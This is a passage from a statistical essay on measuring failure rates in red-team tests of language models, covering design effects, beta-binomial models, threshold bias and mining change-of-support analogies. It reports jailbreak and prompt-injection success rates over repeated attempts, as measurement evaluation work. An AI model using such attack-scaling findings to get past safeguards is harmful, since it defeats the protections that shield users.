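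According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), the "any" rule suits the case of an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, while the "all" rule shows how consistently an attack works. More attempts push the "any" rate up and the "all" rate down. The rate per response stays the same on average, and this is the rate to multiply by the number of responses to estimate how many harmful outputs a model will produce.

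A trial can also be a whole conversation, in which the tester sends several messages, each in reply to the model's last answer, and scores the exchange once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Whether the newer model looks worse therefore depends partly on which kind of trial is used.

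An expert's whole campaign also counts as one trial. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse her formulas in the evaluator's favour by counting each prompt separately. Suppose ten independent campaigns of 100 prompts each find nothing. A tester who treats the prompts as 1,000 independent trials gets an upper 95 per cent bound of 0.3 per cent on the chance that a prompt succeeds. Counting the campaigns as ten trials gives a bound of 26 per cent on the chance that a campaign succeeds, which is what matters if real attackers also adapt.

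### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2, a model it has since replaced, shows how a report can mix two kinds of trial. According to Kaur's reconstruction of the test, Anthropic used 328 prompts, and the model's responses to four of them were scored as more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the failure rate is 1.2 per cent, with a two-sided 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent.

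But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so a claim about real use needs the rate per response, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four flagged prompts produced at least one, the observed rate was between 0.24 per cent (4 of 1,640) and 1.2 per cent (20 of 1,640). According to the card, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case, so the true count probably lay between these extremes.

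Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the 1,640 responses would not be independent even if we knew the count. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against calculating a margin of error as if every answer came from a new question.

### Prompts that fail together

Different prompts can also be related. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, a fixed wording into which they insert different requests. A model may fail on many of these prompts or on none, depending on how well it handles the template.

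The formula for the variance of ore blocks applies here too. For a group of *m* prompts, it can be rearranged as

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance of the average of *m* independent prompts. Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

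Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29 per cent of the nominal size. A test with 500 prompts from 20 templates is therefore about as precise as one with 147 independent prompts. If the same 500 prompts came from 100 templates, five from each, the design effect would be 1.4 and the effective sample size 357.

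Adding more prompts to a template soon adds little information. At a correlation ρ of 0.1, a template's 25 prompts are equivalent to about 7.4 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to about 9.2, and no number is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or ten. The same limit explains why the million pieces in a block of the BCIT iron ore were equivalent to only four independent ones.

In ore, the arithmetic gives the true spread of block grades, which a mine exploits when it picks the rich blocks. The same arithmetic gives the error in a red-team test's estimate of the model's overall failure rate. A geologist can predict ρ from the semi-variogram because samples have positions in the ground. Prompts have no such positions, so a tester usually has to estimate ρ from the results.

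Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three tests of ability rather than safety. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. Accounting for the similarity between versions of the same question made the standard error 1.9 times as large as the usual formula gives. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the test was only as precise as one with roughly 700 independent questions. The standard error tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but rose by only 10 per cent on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction can therefore be large or trivial, and a tester cannot tell which without looking at the results group by group.

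Software such as *evalci* (2026) now makes this correction, but the correction works well only with enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups directly gave reliable margins of error across sample sizes.

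### A distribution for unequal prompts

To model the groups directly, a tester needs a distribution for failure rates that differ from prompt to prompt or template to template. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The relative frequency of a failure rate *p* is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1),

and the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1 per cent. Half the prompts in such a pool have failure rates below 0.7 per cent, and about one in 160 has a rate above 5 per cent.

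If the tester takes *n* responses to a prompt drawn from the pool, the number of failures, *k*, follows the beta-binomial distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use it to model repeated attacks:

Pr(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*)/B(*a*, *b*).

C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose which trials fail, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes the probabilities in a beta distribution add up to 1. The formula is a binomial distribution averaged over all the failure rates a prompt might have. The correlation between two responses to the same prompt is

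ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

For Beta(1, 99), the correlation between responses to the same prompt is only 1/101. Five responses to each of 200 prompts therefore estimate the overall rate almost as precisely as one response to each of 1,000 prompts, with a design effect of 1.04. A hundred responses to each of ten prompts would have a design effect of 1.98.

This may seem to contradict Miller's warning, but the size of the problem depends on where the variance lies. He divides the variance of an estimated score much as Krige divided the variance of ore. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, it is

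(variance between questions + average variance within questions/*K*)/*n*.

More answers per question reduce only the second term. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, a third of the variance lies between questions, so extra answers cannot remove more than two-thirds of the total. If failure rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, only about 1 per cent of the variance lies between prompts. If instead one prompt in 100 always fails and the rest never do, all the variance lies between prompts, and repeated responses do not reduce it.

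The same model can describe templates. If templates have an average failure rate of 1 per cent and prompts within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the templates' failure rates follow a Beta(0.09, 8.91) distribution. A test of 300 independent prompts would have a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. If the 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with 25 prompts each, the chance rises to 23 per cent, because the failures are concentrated in a few templates that the test may miss. At 25 prompts per template, the test would need 25 templates, or 625 prompts, to bring the chance back below 5 per cent.

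A simpler method would divide 300 by the design effect of 3.4 and treat the test as 88 independent prompts, which gives a 41 per cent chance of a clean result. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial calculation because the design effect corrects the variance but does not give the right probability of seeing no failures.

### At least one failure in many attempts

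If a tester scores each prompt by the fraction of its responses that are harmful, the score is an average, like the grade of a block. Its expected value is therefore the same for five responses as for 500.

The probability of at least one failure in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, where *p* is the failure rate per attempt, so a rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt becomes 9.5 per cent over 100 attempts. Something similar would happen if a mine labelled a block rich whenever any piece inside it was rich. Larger blocks would get the label more often, even though the deposit held no more metal. Mines instead define a block's grade as an average, so the support effect can't be used to predict how an "at least one failure" rate will change.

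The change also depends on how failure rates vary between prompts. For Beta(1, 99), the relative frequency of *p* is 99(1 − *p*)⁹⁸, and a prompt with failure rate *p* gives no failures in *k* responses with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Multiplying the two and averaging over all values of *p* gives

∫ 99(1 − *p*)⁹⁸⁺*ᵏ* d*p* = 99/(99 + *k*),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For 100 responses this is 99/199, so 50.3 per cent of prompts are expected to fail at least once. If every prompt had a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, the figure would be 63.4 per cent. The table compares these two pools with one in which a few prompts always fail. All three have the same failure rate per response.

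| Responses per prompt | All prompts at 1% (%) | Beta(1, 99) (%) | 1 prompt in 100 always fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 50.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 | 91.0 | 1.0 |

For a given mean failure rate, variation between prompts always lowers the "at least one" rate. When prompts vary, more of the failures come from the same prompts, and only the first failure in each prompt's 100 responses counts.

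Published results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan of attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Identical, independent attempts would have reached 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. A beta distribution of success rates across attacks, fitted to the first two results, predicts about 85 per cent for 100 attempts, which is also too high. Perhaps some attacks had almost no chance of working, or repeated attempts were not independent. Either way, the beta distribution is a convenient assumption that a tester should check.

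The number of attempts per request can change which attack method ranks higher. Feng and colleagues compared attack methods on 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini and found that one method succeeded less often than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. This can happen when the first method has a small chance of success on most requests and the second has a large chance on a few. Feng and colleagues also forecast success over many more attempts, and they note that their fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests and one test procedure.

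Developers do not all report results for the same number of attempts. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from 2026 lists Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, but a single score from OpenAI for GPT-5.5. That score and Anthropic's 100-attempt figure would measure different quantities even if the attacks were the same.

### When can two success rates be compared?

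Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing for the claim in question, and measurement validity requires that each observed rate be a good measure of its own probability. They compare violating conceptual coherence to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. A larger trial would make both percentages more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

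A published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For each prompt, the study picked the most promising of 392 responses from the first method but took only one response from the second. The gap may still reflect a real difference between the methods, but these two figures cannot establish it.

To separate the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own test on 100 prompts, with 49 responses under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20 per cent except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. More random settings made many prompts less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had almost none. The successes therefore spread across more prompts with little change in the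 mean, as they do between the right and left columns of the table above.

Even the label "Top-1" has two meanings in this literature. Some studies count a prompt as a success if any of several methods works on it. Others report the success rate of the single method that works on the most prompts. If one method succeeds on half of the prompts and another on the other half, the success rate is 100 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second. A study that uses the same prompts to choose the best method and to measure its success rate also introduces the selection bias that arises when a developer picks the best of several model versions.

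Failure rates are also hard to compare between hazard categories because nobody has matched the categories' prompts for difficulty. A model might face easy requests about adult content and hard ones about hate speech, and its failure rates would then differ because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if each category's prompts represent the requests real users make in that category. The rates then show where the model fails more often in use, but not whether it is inherently weaker there.

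They also checked ten prompts about political activities from a published test against the OpenAI policy behind that category. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were harmless. Many asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to do it. Sampling more responses to those ten prompts would measure the model's answers more precisely, but most of the answers would still be poor evidence of a policy violation.

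## Is the share of prompts or categories above a threshold biased like tonnage?

Yes, the share of prompts or categories whose observed failure rates exceed a threshold is biased, even though each observed rate is unbiased. Noise makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones, so usually too few appear to exceed a low threshold and too many appear to exceed a high one. Krige's gold blocks showed the same pattern when the mine listed them by the plain averages of their samples.

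Testing more units does not reduce the average error in the share. With 100 outputs per prompt, the average error is the same for 10,000 prompts as for 50. It depends on the number of outputs per unit, the position of the threshold and the distribution of the true rates.

### How noise moves units across a threshold

Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent. A prompt or category with a true failure rate of 4 per cent will appear to be above it if noise adds more than 1 percentage point, and one with a true rate of 6 per cent will appear to be below it if noise subtracts more than 1 point. If equal numbers lie just below and just above the threshold, and the noise is the same on both sides, these errors cancel. If more lie just below it than just above, more cross upwards than downwards, and the measured share above the threshold is too high.

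To calculate the difference, let *f*(*p*) be the density of true rates, so that a narrow range of width *w* around *p* contains a fraction *f*(*p*) × *w* of the units. Let *c* be the threshold and *e* the noise, which averages zero, and suppose for now that *e* has the same distribution for every unit. A unit at a distance *u* below the threshold crosses it when *e* is greater than *u*. The fraction of all units that cross upwards is therefore

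∫ *f*(*c* − *u*) × Pr(*e* > *u*) d*u*,

where the integral runs over all positive *u*. Close to the threshold, the density is roughly a straight line, *f*(*c* − *u*) ≈ *f*(*c*) − *u* *f*′(*c*), where *f*′ is the slope. Substituting this gives

upward crossings ≈ *f*(*c*) × *A* − ½*f*′(*c*) × *U*,

downward crossings ≈ *f*(*c*) × *B* + ½*f*′(*c*) × *D*.

*A* is the average of the noise when negative values count as zero, and *U* is the average of its square on the same basis. *B* and *D* are the same averages for the size of the negative noise. Since the noise averages zero, *A* equals *B*, and the first terms cancel when we subtract. *U* and *D* add up to the variance of the noise, *v*, which leaves

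bias in the share above *c* ≈ −½ × *v* × *f*′(*c*).

In a red-team test the noise is not the same for every unit, because the variance of an observed rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* and grows with *p* when failures are rare. The same steps then apply to the product of the variance and the density:

bias ≈ −½ × the slope at *c* of [*v*(*p*) × *f*(*p*)].

The share is biased upward where the product falls as the rate increases, and downward where it rises. The bias can be downward even when slightly fewer units lie above the threshold than below it, if the units above are noisy enough that more of them cross it than units from below.

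The astronomer Arthur Eddington derived a version of this result in 1913, when he worked out how measurement errors distort counts of stars and other objects. *Influence of a generalized Eddington bias on galaxy counts* (Teerikorpi, 2004) gives Eddington's formula for errors of constant size, in which the observed density exceeds the true density *f* by about half the noise variance *v* times the curvature of *f*. Adding this up over all values above a threshold *c* shows that the observed share exceeds the true share by about −½ × *v* × *f*′(*c*).

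Teerikorpi also shows that the formula for constant noise can fail badly when the noise varies. In one simulation, the measurements were less accurate for fainter galaxies, and the true counts rose with faintness at a slope of 0.44. The formula implied that errors would raise the observed slope to 0.46, but they raised it to 0.53.

X-ray astronomy is even closer to red-teaming, because a telescope may identify a source from only a few photon counts. Wang explains in *Correction for the Flux Measurement Bias in X-ray Source Detection* that faint sources greatly outnumber bright ones, so more faint sources appear too bright than bright sources appear too faint.

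Economists face this problem when they count people below a poverty line using incomes measured with error. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare measurement and measurement error*, found that the approximate distortion in poverty measures depends on the variance of the error and the distribution of incomes, but not on the form of the error distribution. In the derivation above, the noise likewise affects the result only through its variance.

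### Where the bias changes direction

For beta-distributed failure rates, the direction follows a simple rule. The density of Beta(*a*, *b*) is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and multiplying by the binomial variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* raises each power by one. The product is proportional to *p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^*b*, which rises until *p* reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*) and falls after that. This turning point is the mean, *m*. Working out the slope gives

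bias ≈ (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *m*) × *f*(*c*)/(2*n*).

The share is therefore too low for thresholds below the mean and too high for thresholds above it. The factor (*a* + *b*)/*n* is exactly the average noise variance divided by the variance of the true rates. For Beta(1, 99) and 100 outputs per prompt, it equals 1, so half the variance in the observed rates is noise.

The ratio of noise variance to true variance is much smaller for attacks that often succeed. Feng and colleagues found that common jailbreak methods typically have fitted values of *a* below 1 and *b* below 2. With 100 attempts per request, the noise variance is then less than 3 per cent of the true variance, and the bias is slight. With five attempts, the noise variance could be as much as 60 per cent of the true variance. Feng and colleagues warn against ignoring this noise when fitting a distribution to rates observed over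 few attempts.

The mean is not always the turning point. Suppose the true rates are lognormal, with a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s* for their logarithms. If the noise has a standard deviation proportional to the rate, as it roughly does for samples from a gold block, the bias changes direction at

*c* = *m* × exp(*s*²/2),

which is above the mean. (The formula for the crossing of two lognormal distributions gives the same value when their spreads are almost equal.) Binomial noise grows more slowly, with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the rate when failures are rare. The turning point for lognormal rates is then close to the median, *m* × exp(−*s*²/2), which is below the mean. If *m* is 1 per cent and *s* is 1, the bias changes direction at 1.65 per cent with proportional noise but at 0.61 per cent with binomial noise.

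The rule can fail when a pool has two distinct groups of prompts. Suppose nine prompts in ten have a failure rate of 1 per cent and the tenth has a rate of 10 per cent, so the mean is 1.9 per cent. The tester takes 100 outputs from each prompt and sets the threshold at 7.5 per cent, about four times the mean. Almost none of the prompts with the lower rate will have eight or more failures, but a prompt with the higher rate has a 21 per cent chance of having fewer than eight. The expected share above the threshold is therefore 7.9 per cent, while the true share is 10 per cent. The share is understated because the group nearest the threshold lies above it, so sampling error moves more prompts below the threshold than above it.

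### A pool with a mean of 1 per cent

The formula is an approximation that works best when the noise is small, but the beta-binomial distribution gives exact answers. In a pool of prompts whose failure rates follow Beta(1, 99), the true share of prompts above a threshold *c* is (1 − *c*)⁹⁹. If a tester samples 100 outputs from each prompt, the share with at least one failure is 100/199. Multiplying that by 99/198 gives the share with at least two, multiplying the result by 98/197 gives at least three, and so on.

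| Threshold (%) | Truly above (%) | Observed above (%) | Truly above but missed (%) | Truly below but flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 18.3 | 7.7 |
| 2.5 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

All figures are percentages of the whole pool. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, half the mean, the test counts about a sixth fewer prompts above the threshold than there are. It counts one and a half times the true number at 2.5 per cent and nearly three times the true number at 4.5 per cent.

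The last two columns show that the error in the total is smaller than the number of misclassified prompts. At the 2.5 per cent threshold, the test wrongly flags 7.2 per cent of the pool and misses 2.9 per cent, so the share it reports is biased upwards by 4.3 points. More than half of the flagged prompts are actually below the threshold. The test is therefore worse at identifying which prompts a developer should fix than at estimating how many there are.

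The bias formula gives −15.1, +6.2 and +1.9 percentage points for these three thresholds, while the exact values are −10.6, +4.3 and +2.0. Its signs are correct, but it is inaccurate at the lower thresholds because the noise is as large as the differences between prompts.

### When the threshold is a possible result

With 100 outputs, the observed rate must be a whole percentage. None of the thresholds in the table is a whole percentage, so counting prompts "above" the threshold gives the same result as counting those "at or above" it. With 1,000 outputs, the possible rates are 0.1 percentage points apart and include all three thresholds, so the two counts can differ. The next table gives both counts and adds a threshold at the mean.

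| Threshold (%) | Truly above (%) | 100 outputs: above (%) | 100 outputs: at or above (%) | 1,000 outputs: above (%) | 1,000 outputs: at or above (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| 1.0 | 37.0 | 25.1 | 50.3 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| 2.5 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With 100 outputs per prompt and a threshold of 1 per cent, a quarter of the prompts in the pool fail more than once and another quarter fail exactly once. Changing "above 1 per cent" to "at least 1 per cent" therefore doubles the measured share from a quarter to half. The true share is about halfway between the two, and the wording makes no difference to it because practically no prompt has a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent.

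Changing the number of outputs can have the same effect as changing the wording. With 99 outputs instead of 100, a single failure is just above 1 per cent, as in the test of a single model, and the share "above 1 per cent" jumps from 25.1 to 50.0 per cent. Round sample sizes often put a whole number of failures exactly on a round threshold, and a reader who doesn't know the exact rule could mistake the jump for a difference between models.

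A tester can separate this problem from the bias by counting each prompt that falls exactly on the threshold as half a prompt. For 1,000 outputs, the shares are then 59.5, 8.8 and 1.2 per cent at thresholds of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. The remaining errors are −1.4, +0.6 and +0.2 points, and the formula gives −1.5, +0.6 and +0.2, so it is accurate once the noise is small. With the threshold at the mean, the half-count gives 37.0 per cent, which matches the true share.

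The formula has *n* in the denominator, so collecting ten times as many outputs per prompt reduces the bias to about a tenth, but it reduces the typical error in a single prompt's rate only to about a third. A test can therefore give a good estimate of the share above a threshold while its estimates for individual prompts are still rough.

### One output per prompt

Many tests take only one output from each prompt, so each prompt's observed failure rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. A prompt therefore exceeds any threshold below 100 per cent if its one output is harmful, and the expected share of prompts above the threshold is the average failure rate of the pool. If the true failure rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, that share is 1 per cent whether the threshold is 0.1 per cent, which 91 per cent of prompts truly exceed, or 50 per cent, which practically none do.

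A test like this can't distinguish a model that fails half the time on ten of 100 prompts from one that fails 5 per cent of the time on all of them, since both average five failures. The result is a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it doesn't show how failure rates vary among the prompts.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often one answer is unrepresentative of a model's answers to the same prompt. Larsen put 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of the 20 about 92.5 per cent of the time.

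That figure relies on majority labels, which in effect compare the compliance rate with a very high threshold. If a model complies with a request once in 20 attempts, the majority label is "refusal", and a single refusal counts as correct. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the same refusal would be misleading, because the model's observed compliance rate is 5 per cent. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for harmful instructions received eight compliant answers, nine partial ones and three refusals. A tester who counts only full compliance as harmful and samples one of those answers at random would miss this prompt 60 per cent of the time, though its observed rate is 40 per cent.

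Agreement also depends on temperature. When the model always chose the most likely next word, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90.3 per cent at the highest temperature. The main result combines four temperatures, so the 20 answers are not repeated trials under the same conditions.

### Small counties and small schools

When units have different numbers of trials, those with the fewest trials have the noisiest results and tend to fill both ends of a ranking. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives the example of kidney cancer rates in United States counties. The counties in the lowest tenth and those in the highest tenth are both mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often adjacent, so the low rates are not good evidence that country life is healthy.

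Both groups have small populations. As Wainer points out, a county of 100 people with no cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest. Rates in the smallest counties range from 0 to about 20 per 100,000, while those in the largest are all close to 5.

Wainer found the same pattern in schools. In the late 1990s, the Gates Foundation began to support smaller schools on a large scale, and part of the case for them was that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked the reading scores of ten- and eleven-year-olds at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools and nine of the 50 worst were among the 50 smallest, where one or two of each would be expected if size made no difference. Across all the schools, size was almost unrelated to the average score, and among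 older pupils the larger schools did better.

Hazard categories in a red-team test can behave like these counties. Suppose every category has a true failure rate of 5 per cent, but the tester uses 24 prompts for some categories and 264 for others, with one output per prompt. A category with 24 prompts has a 29 per cent chance of showing no failures and a 12 per cent chance of an observed rate above 10 per cent. For a category with 264 prompts, each of these chances is less than one in 1,000. The best and worst categories in the results would almost all be small ones, even though the true rates are equal.

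Larsen's results by category show why the size of a category matters. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable, compared with six of the 30 (20 per cent) about misinformation. Larsen suggests this is because safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm. That may be right, but if the six unstable prompts had been scattered at random among these 45, there would be a 7 per cent chance that none concerned self-harm. At the other extreme, 89 per cent of the 112 prompts about copyright were unstable, a result too large for chance to explain.

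### What repeated sampling has shown so far

A direct test of the prediction would need many outputs from each of many harmful prompts. The tester would use all the outputs to estimate the share of prompts with a failure rate above a threshold such as 1 per cent, then repeat the estimate with fewer outputs per prompt to see how the share changed. No published safety evaluation appears to have done this, but several come close.

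*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has the most suitable data, with 10,000 outputs from each of five models for each of 313 harmful prompts. The published comparison counts prompts with at least one harmful output, so its threshold is zero. Noise can only lower this share, because a sample can miss rare failures but can't show failures for a prompt that never fails. As expected, the shares rose steeply with more outputs per prompt. Between one output and 10,000, the share rose from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo 3 7B.

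These figures support the prediction for low thresholds, with two reservations. First, the single output was the model's most likely answer, while the 10,000 were random samples, so the two differed in more than the number of outputs. Second, the judge's errors accumulate over 10,000 outputs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of completely safe prompts would have at least one flagged output.

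*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also uses a threshold of zero. It reports a "perfect-prompt fraction", the share of prompts with no observed failures in three outputs, which was a large majority for several models. Three outputs give very little information about a prompt's failure rate. In the Beta(1, 99) pool, every prompt has a failure rate above zero, yet 97 per cent would be counted as perfect. The tests also ran at a temperature of zero, where the three outputs are likely to be nearly identical and so give even less information.

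For high thresholds, the closest evidence concerns reasoning tasks rather than harmful output. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) studies Pass^*k*, the probability that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. With *k* = 60, Pass^*k* is close to zero unless the model's success rate on the task is about 99 per cent or more, so its average over many tasks is similar to the share of tasks above a very high threshold.

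Tironi and colleagues point out that calculating Pass^*k* from observed success rates overestimates it on average. A task with a true success rate of 95 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of 60 successes in a row. But it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in all of ten trials, which would give an estimated Pass^60 of 100 per cent. Across 104 combinations of model and benchmark, estimates of Pass^60 from ten trials per task differed by an average of 12 percentage points from estimates based on 80 trials.

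Jones and colleagues forecast the share of prompts above a threshold for harmful behaviour. However, they calculated most of their elicitation probabilities from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, instead of counting harmful outputs. Their figures therefore contain little of the sampling noise that causes the bias, so they can't be used to measure the bias.

### Which mining effect is this?

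The bias in the share above a threshold corresponds to the information effect. The true failure rates stay the same, and the extra spread comes from errors in estimating them. A mine has the same problem when it judges blocks by the plain averages of a few samples. (Kriged estimates usually vary too little instead.)

This differs from the support effect, which is a difference between two sets of true values and would remain even with perfect measurement. The number of outputs per prompt does not affect a prompt's true failure rate, so it is not a form of support. The two effects are easy to confuse because in both cases the figures from small samples are more spread out than the quantities that matter.

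Red-teaming does have a support effect, which appears when a tester groups prompts. Suppose the tester sorts the Beta(1, 99) pool at random into categories of 24 prompts. A category's true failure rate is the average of its prompts' rates, so most of the variation cancels out. The standard deviation of the true rates falls from 0.99 percentage points for prompts to 0.20 for categories. The share above a threshold therefore changes even without noise. At a threshold of 2.5 per cent, 8.2 per cent of prompts have true rates above it, but practically no categories do. At 0.5 per cent, 61 per cent of prompts are above, compared with more than 99 per cent of categories.

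Now suppose the tester takes one output from each prompt. A single failure gives a category an observed rate of 4.2 per cent, so 21 per cent of categories appear to exceed 2.5 per cent. This is the information effect, and it disappears with more testing. With 100 outputs from each prompt, practically no category would appear to be above the threshold. The difference between prompts and categories would still be there. (Real categories are not random groups, and their prompts tend to resemble one another, so their true rates vary more than in this example.)

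The wording of a request is a real example of support. *Estimating Tail Risks* used another AI model to rewrite harmful requests in 25 different ways without changing their meaning. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5 7B had an estimated 0.02 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer. For one of the rewrites, the chance was 45 per cent. Averaged over all 26 wordings, the chance is therefore at least 1.7 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the original wording is below it and the request as a whole is above it, and sampling more outputs would not change either result.

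In some cases, what counts as noise depends on what the tester wants to know. If a category consists of exactly 24 prompts, the only noise is randomness in the model's responses. If the 24 prompts are a sample of the requests people might make in that category, the choice of prompts adds noise too. Similarly, in Wainer's example, a small school's average score this year describes its present pupils exactly, but is only a rough estimate of how well the school would do with other pupils.

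## Can the share above a threshold be corrected?

A tester can remove much of the bias in the share above a threshold by estimating how much of the spread in the observed rates is noise. The correction also depends on an assumption about how the true failure rates are distributed, which matters most when there are few units or few failures. Geologists make a similar correction when they predict block grades from sample grades.

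### From sample grades to block grades

Geologists have several formulas for turning a set of sample grades into a predicted distribution of block grades. Each one starts from the variance factor

*f* = variance of blocks / variance of samples.

For Clark's deposits, *f* is about 0.79 for the iron, 0.52 for the uranium, and 0.48 for the lead and zinc. *A Comparison of Indirect Lognormal and Discrete Gaussian Change Of Support Methods* (Dutaut and Marcotte, 2018) notes that both methods rely on a block variance calculated from the semi-variogram. If the semi-variogram is wrong, the predicted tonnage will be wrong too.

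**The affine correction** moves every grade towards the mean *m* by the same proportion:

*x*′ = *m* + √*f* × (*x* − *m*).

In the iron deposit, where the mean is 48 per cent and √*f* is 0.89, the correction converts a sample grade of 58 per cent to a block grade of 56.9 per cent. It keeps the shape of the distribution, so it is exact when samples and blocks are both normal. It works badly for strongly skewed grades, such as those of the uranium deposit.

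**The indirect lognormal correction** raises each grade to a power instead:

*x*′ = *ax*ᵇ, with *b* = √[ln(1 + *f*σ²/*m*²) / ln(1 + σ²/*m*²)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the samples, and the geologist chooses *a* to keep the mean at *m*. For the uranium deposit, with grades in per cent, *b* is 0.88 and *a* is 0.99. A sample grade of 0.01 per cent becomes 0.017, whereas the affine correction would raise it to 0.090. If the grades are not lognormal, the formula gives the wrong variance. In *A Short Note on an Update to the Change of Support Program*, Zagayevskiy and Deutsch (2011) recommend repeating the adjustment until the mean and the variance are both correct.

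**The discrete Gaussian model** does not need a lognormal distribution. The geologist ranks the sample grades and gives each one a normal score *y*, the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The next step is to write the grade as a sum of curves called Hermite polynomials, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, each with its own coefficient:

sample grade = *m* + φ₁*H*₁(*y*) + φ₂*H*₂(*y*) + φ₃*H*₃(*y*) + …

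*H*₁ is a straight line, *H*₂ a parabola, and the later curves have more bends. For blocks, the formula becomes

block grade = *m* + *r*φ₁*H*₁(*y*) + *r*²φ₂*H*₂(*y*) + *r*³φ₃*H*₃(*y*) + …

The variance of the blocks is then the sum of all the terms *r*²ᵖφₚ², and the geologist chooses *r*, between 0 and 1, so that this sum equals the known block variance. With *r* at 0.88, the straight line keeps 88 per cent of its coefficient, the parabola 77 per cent and the fifth curve 53 per cent. Because the curves' coefficients shrink faster than the line's, the distribution becomes closer to normal as blocks get larger.

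The basic assumption of the discrete Gaussian model is that the score of a random point in a block and the score of the block itself follow a two-variable normal distribution (Chilès, 2012, *Validity range of the discrete Gaussian change-of-support model and its variant*). The factor *r* is the correlation between the two scores. For lognormal grades, *r* equals *b*, and the model gives the same answer as the indirect lognormal correction.

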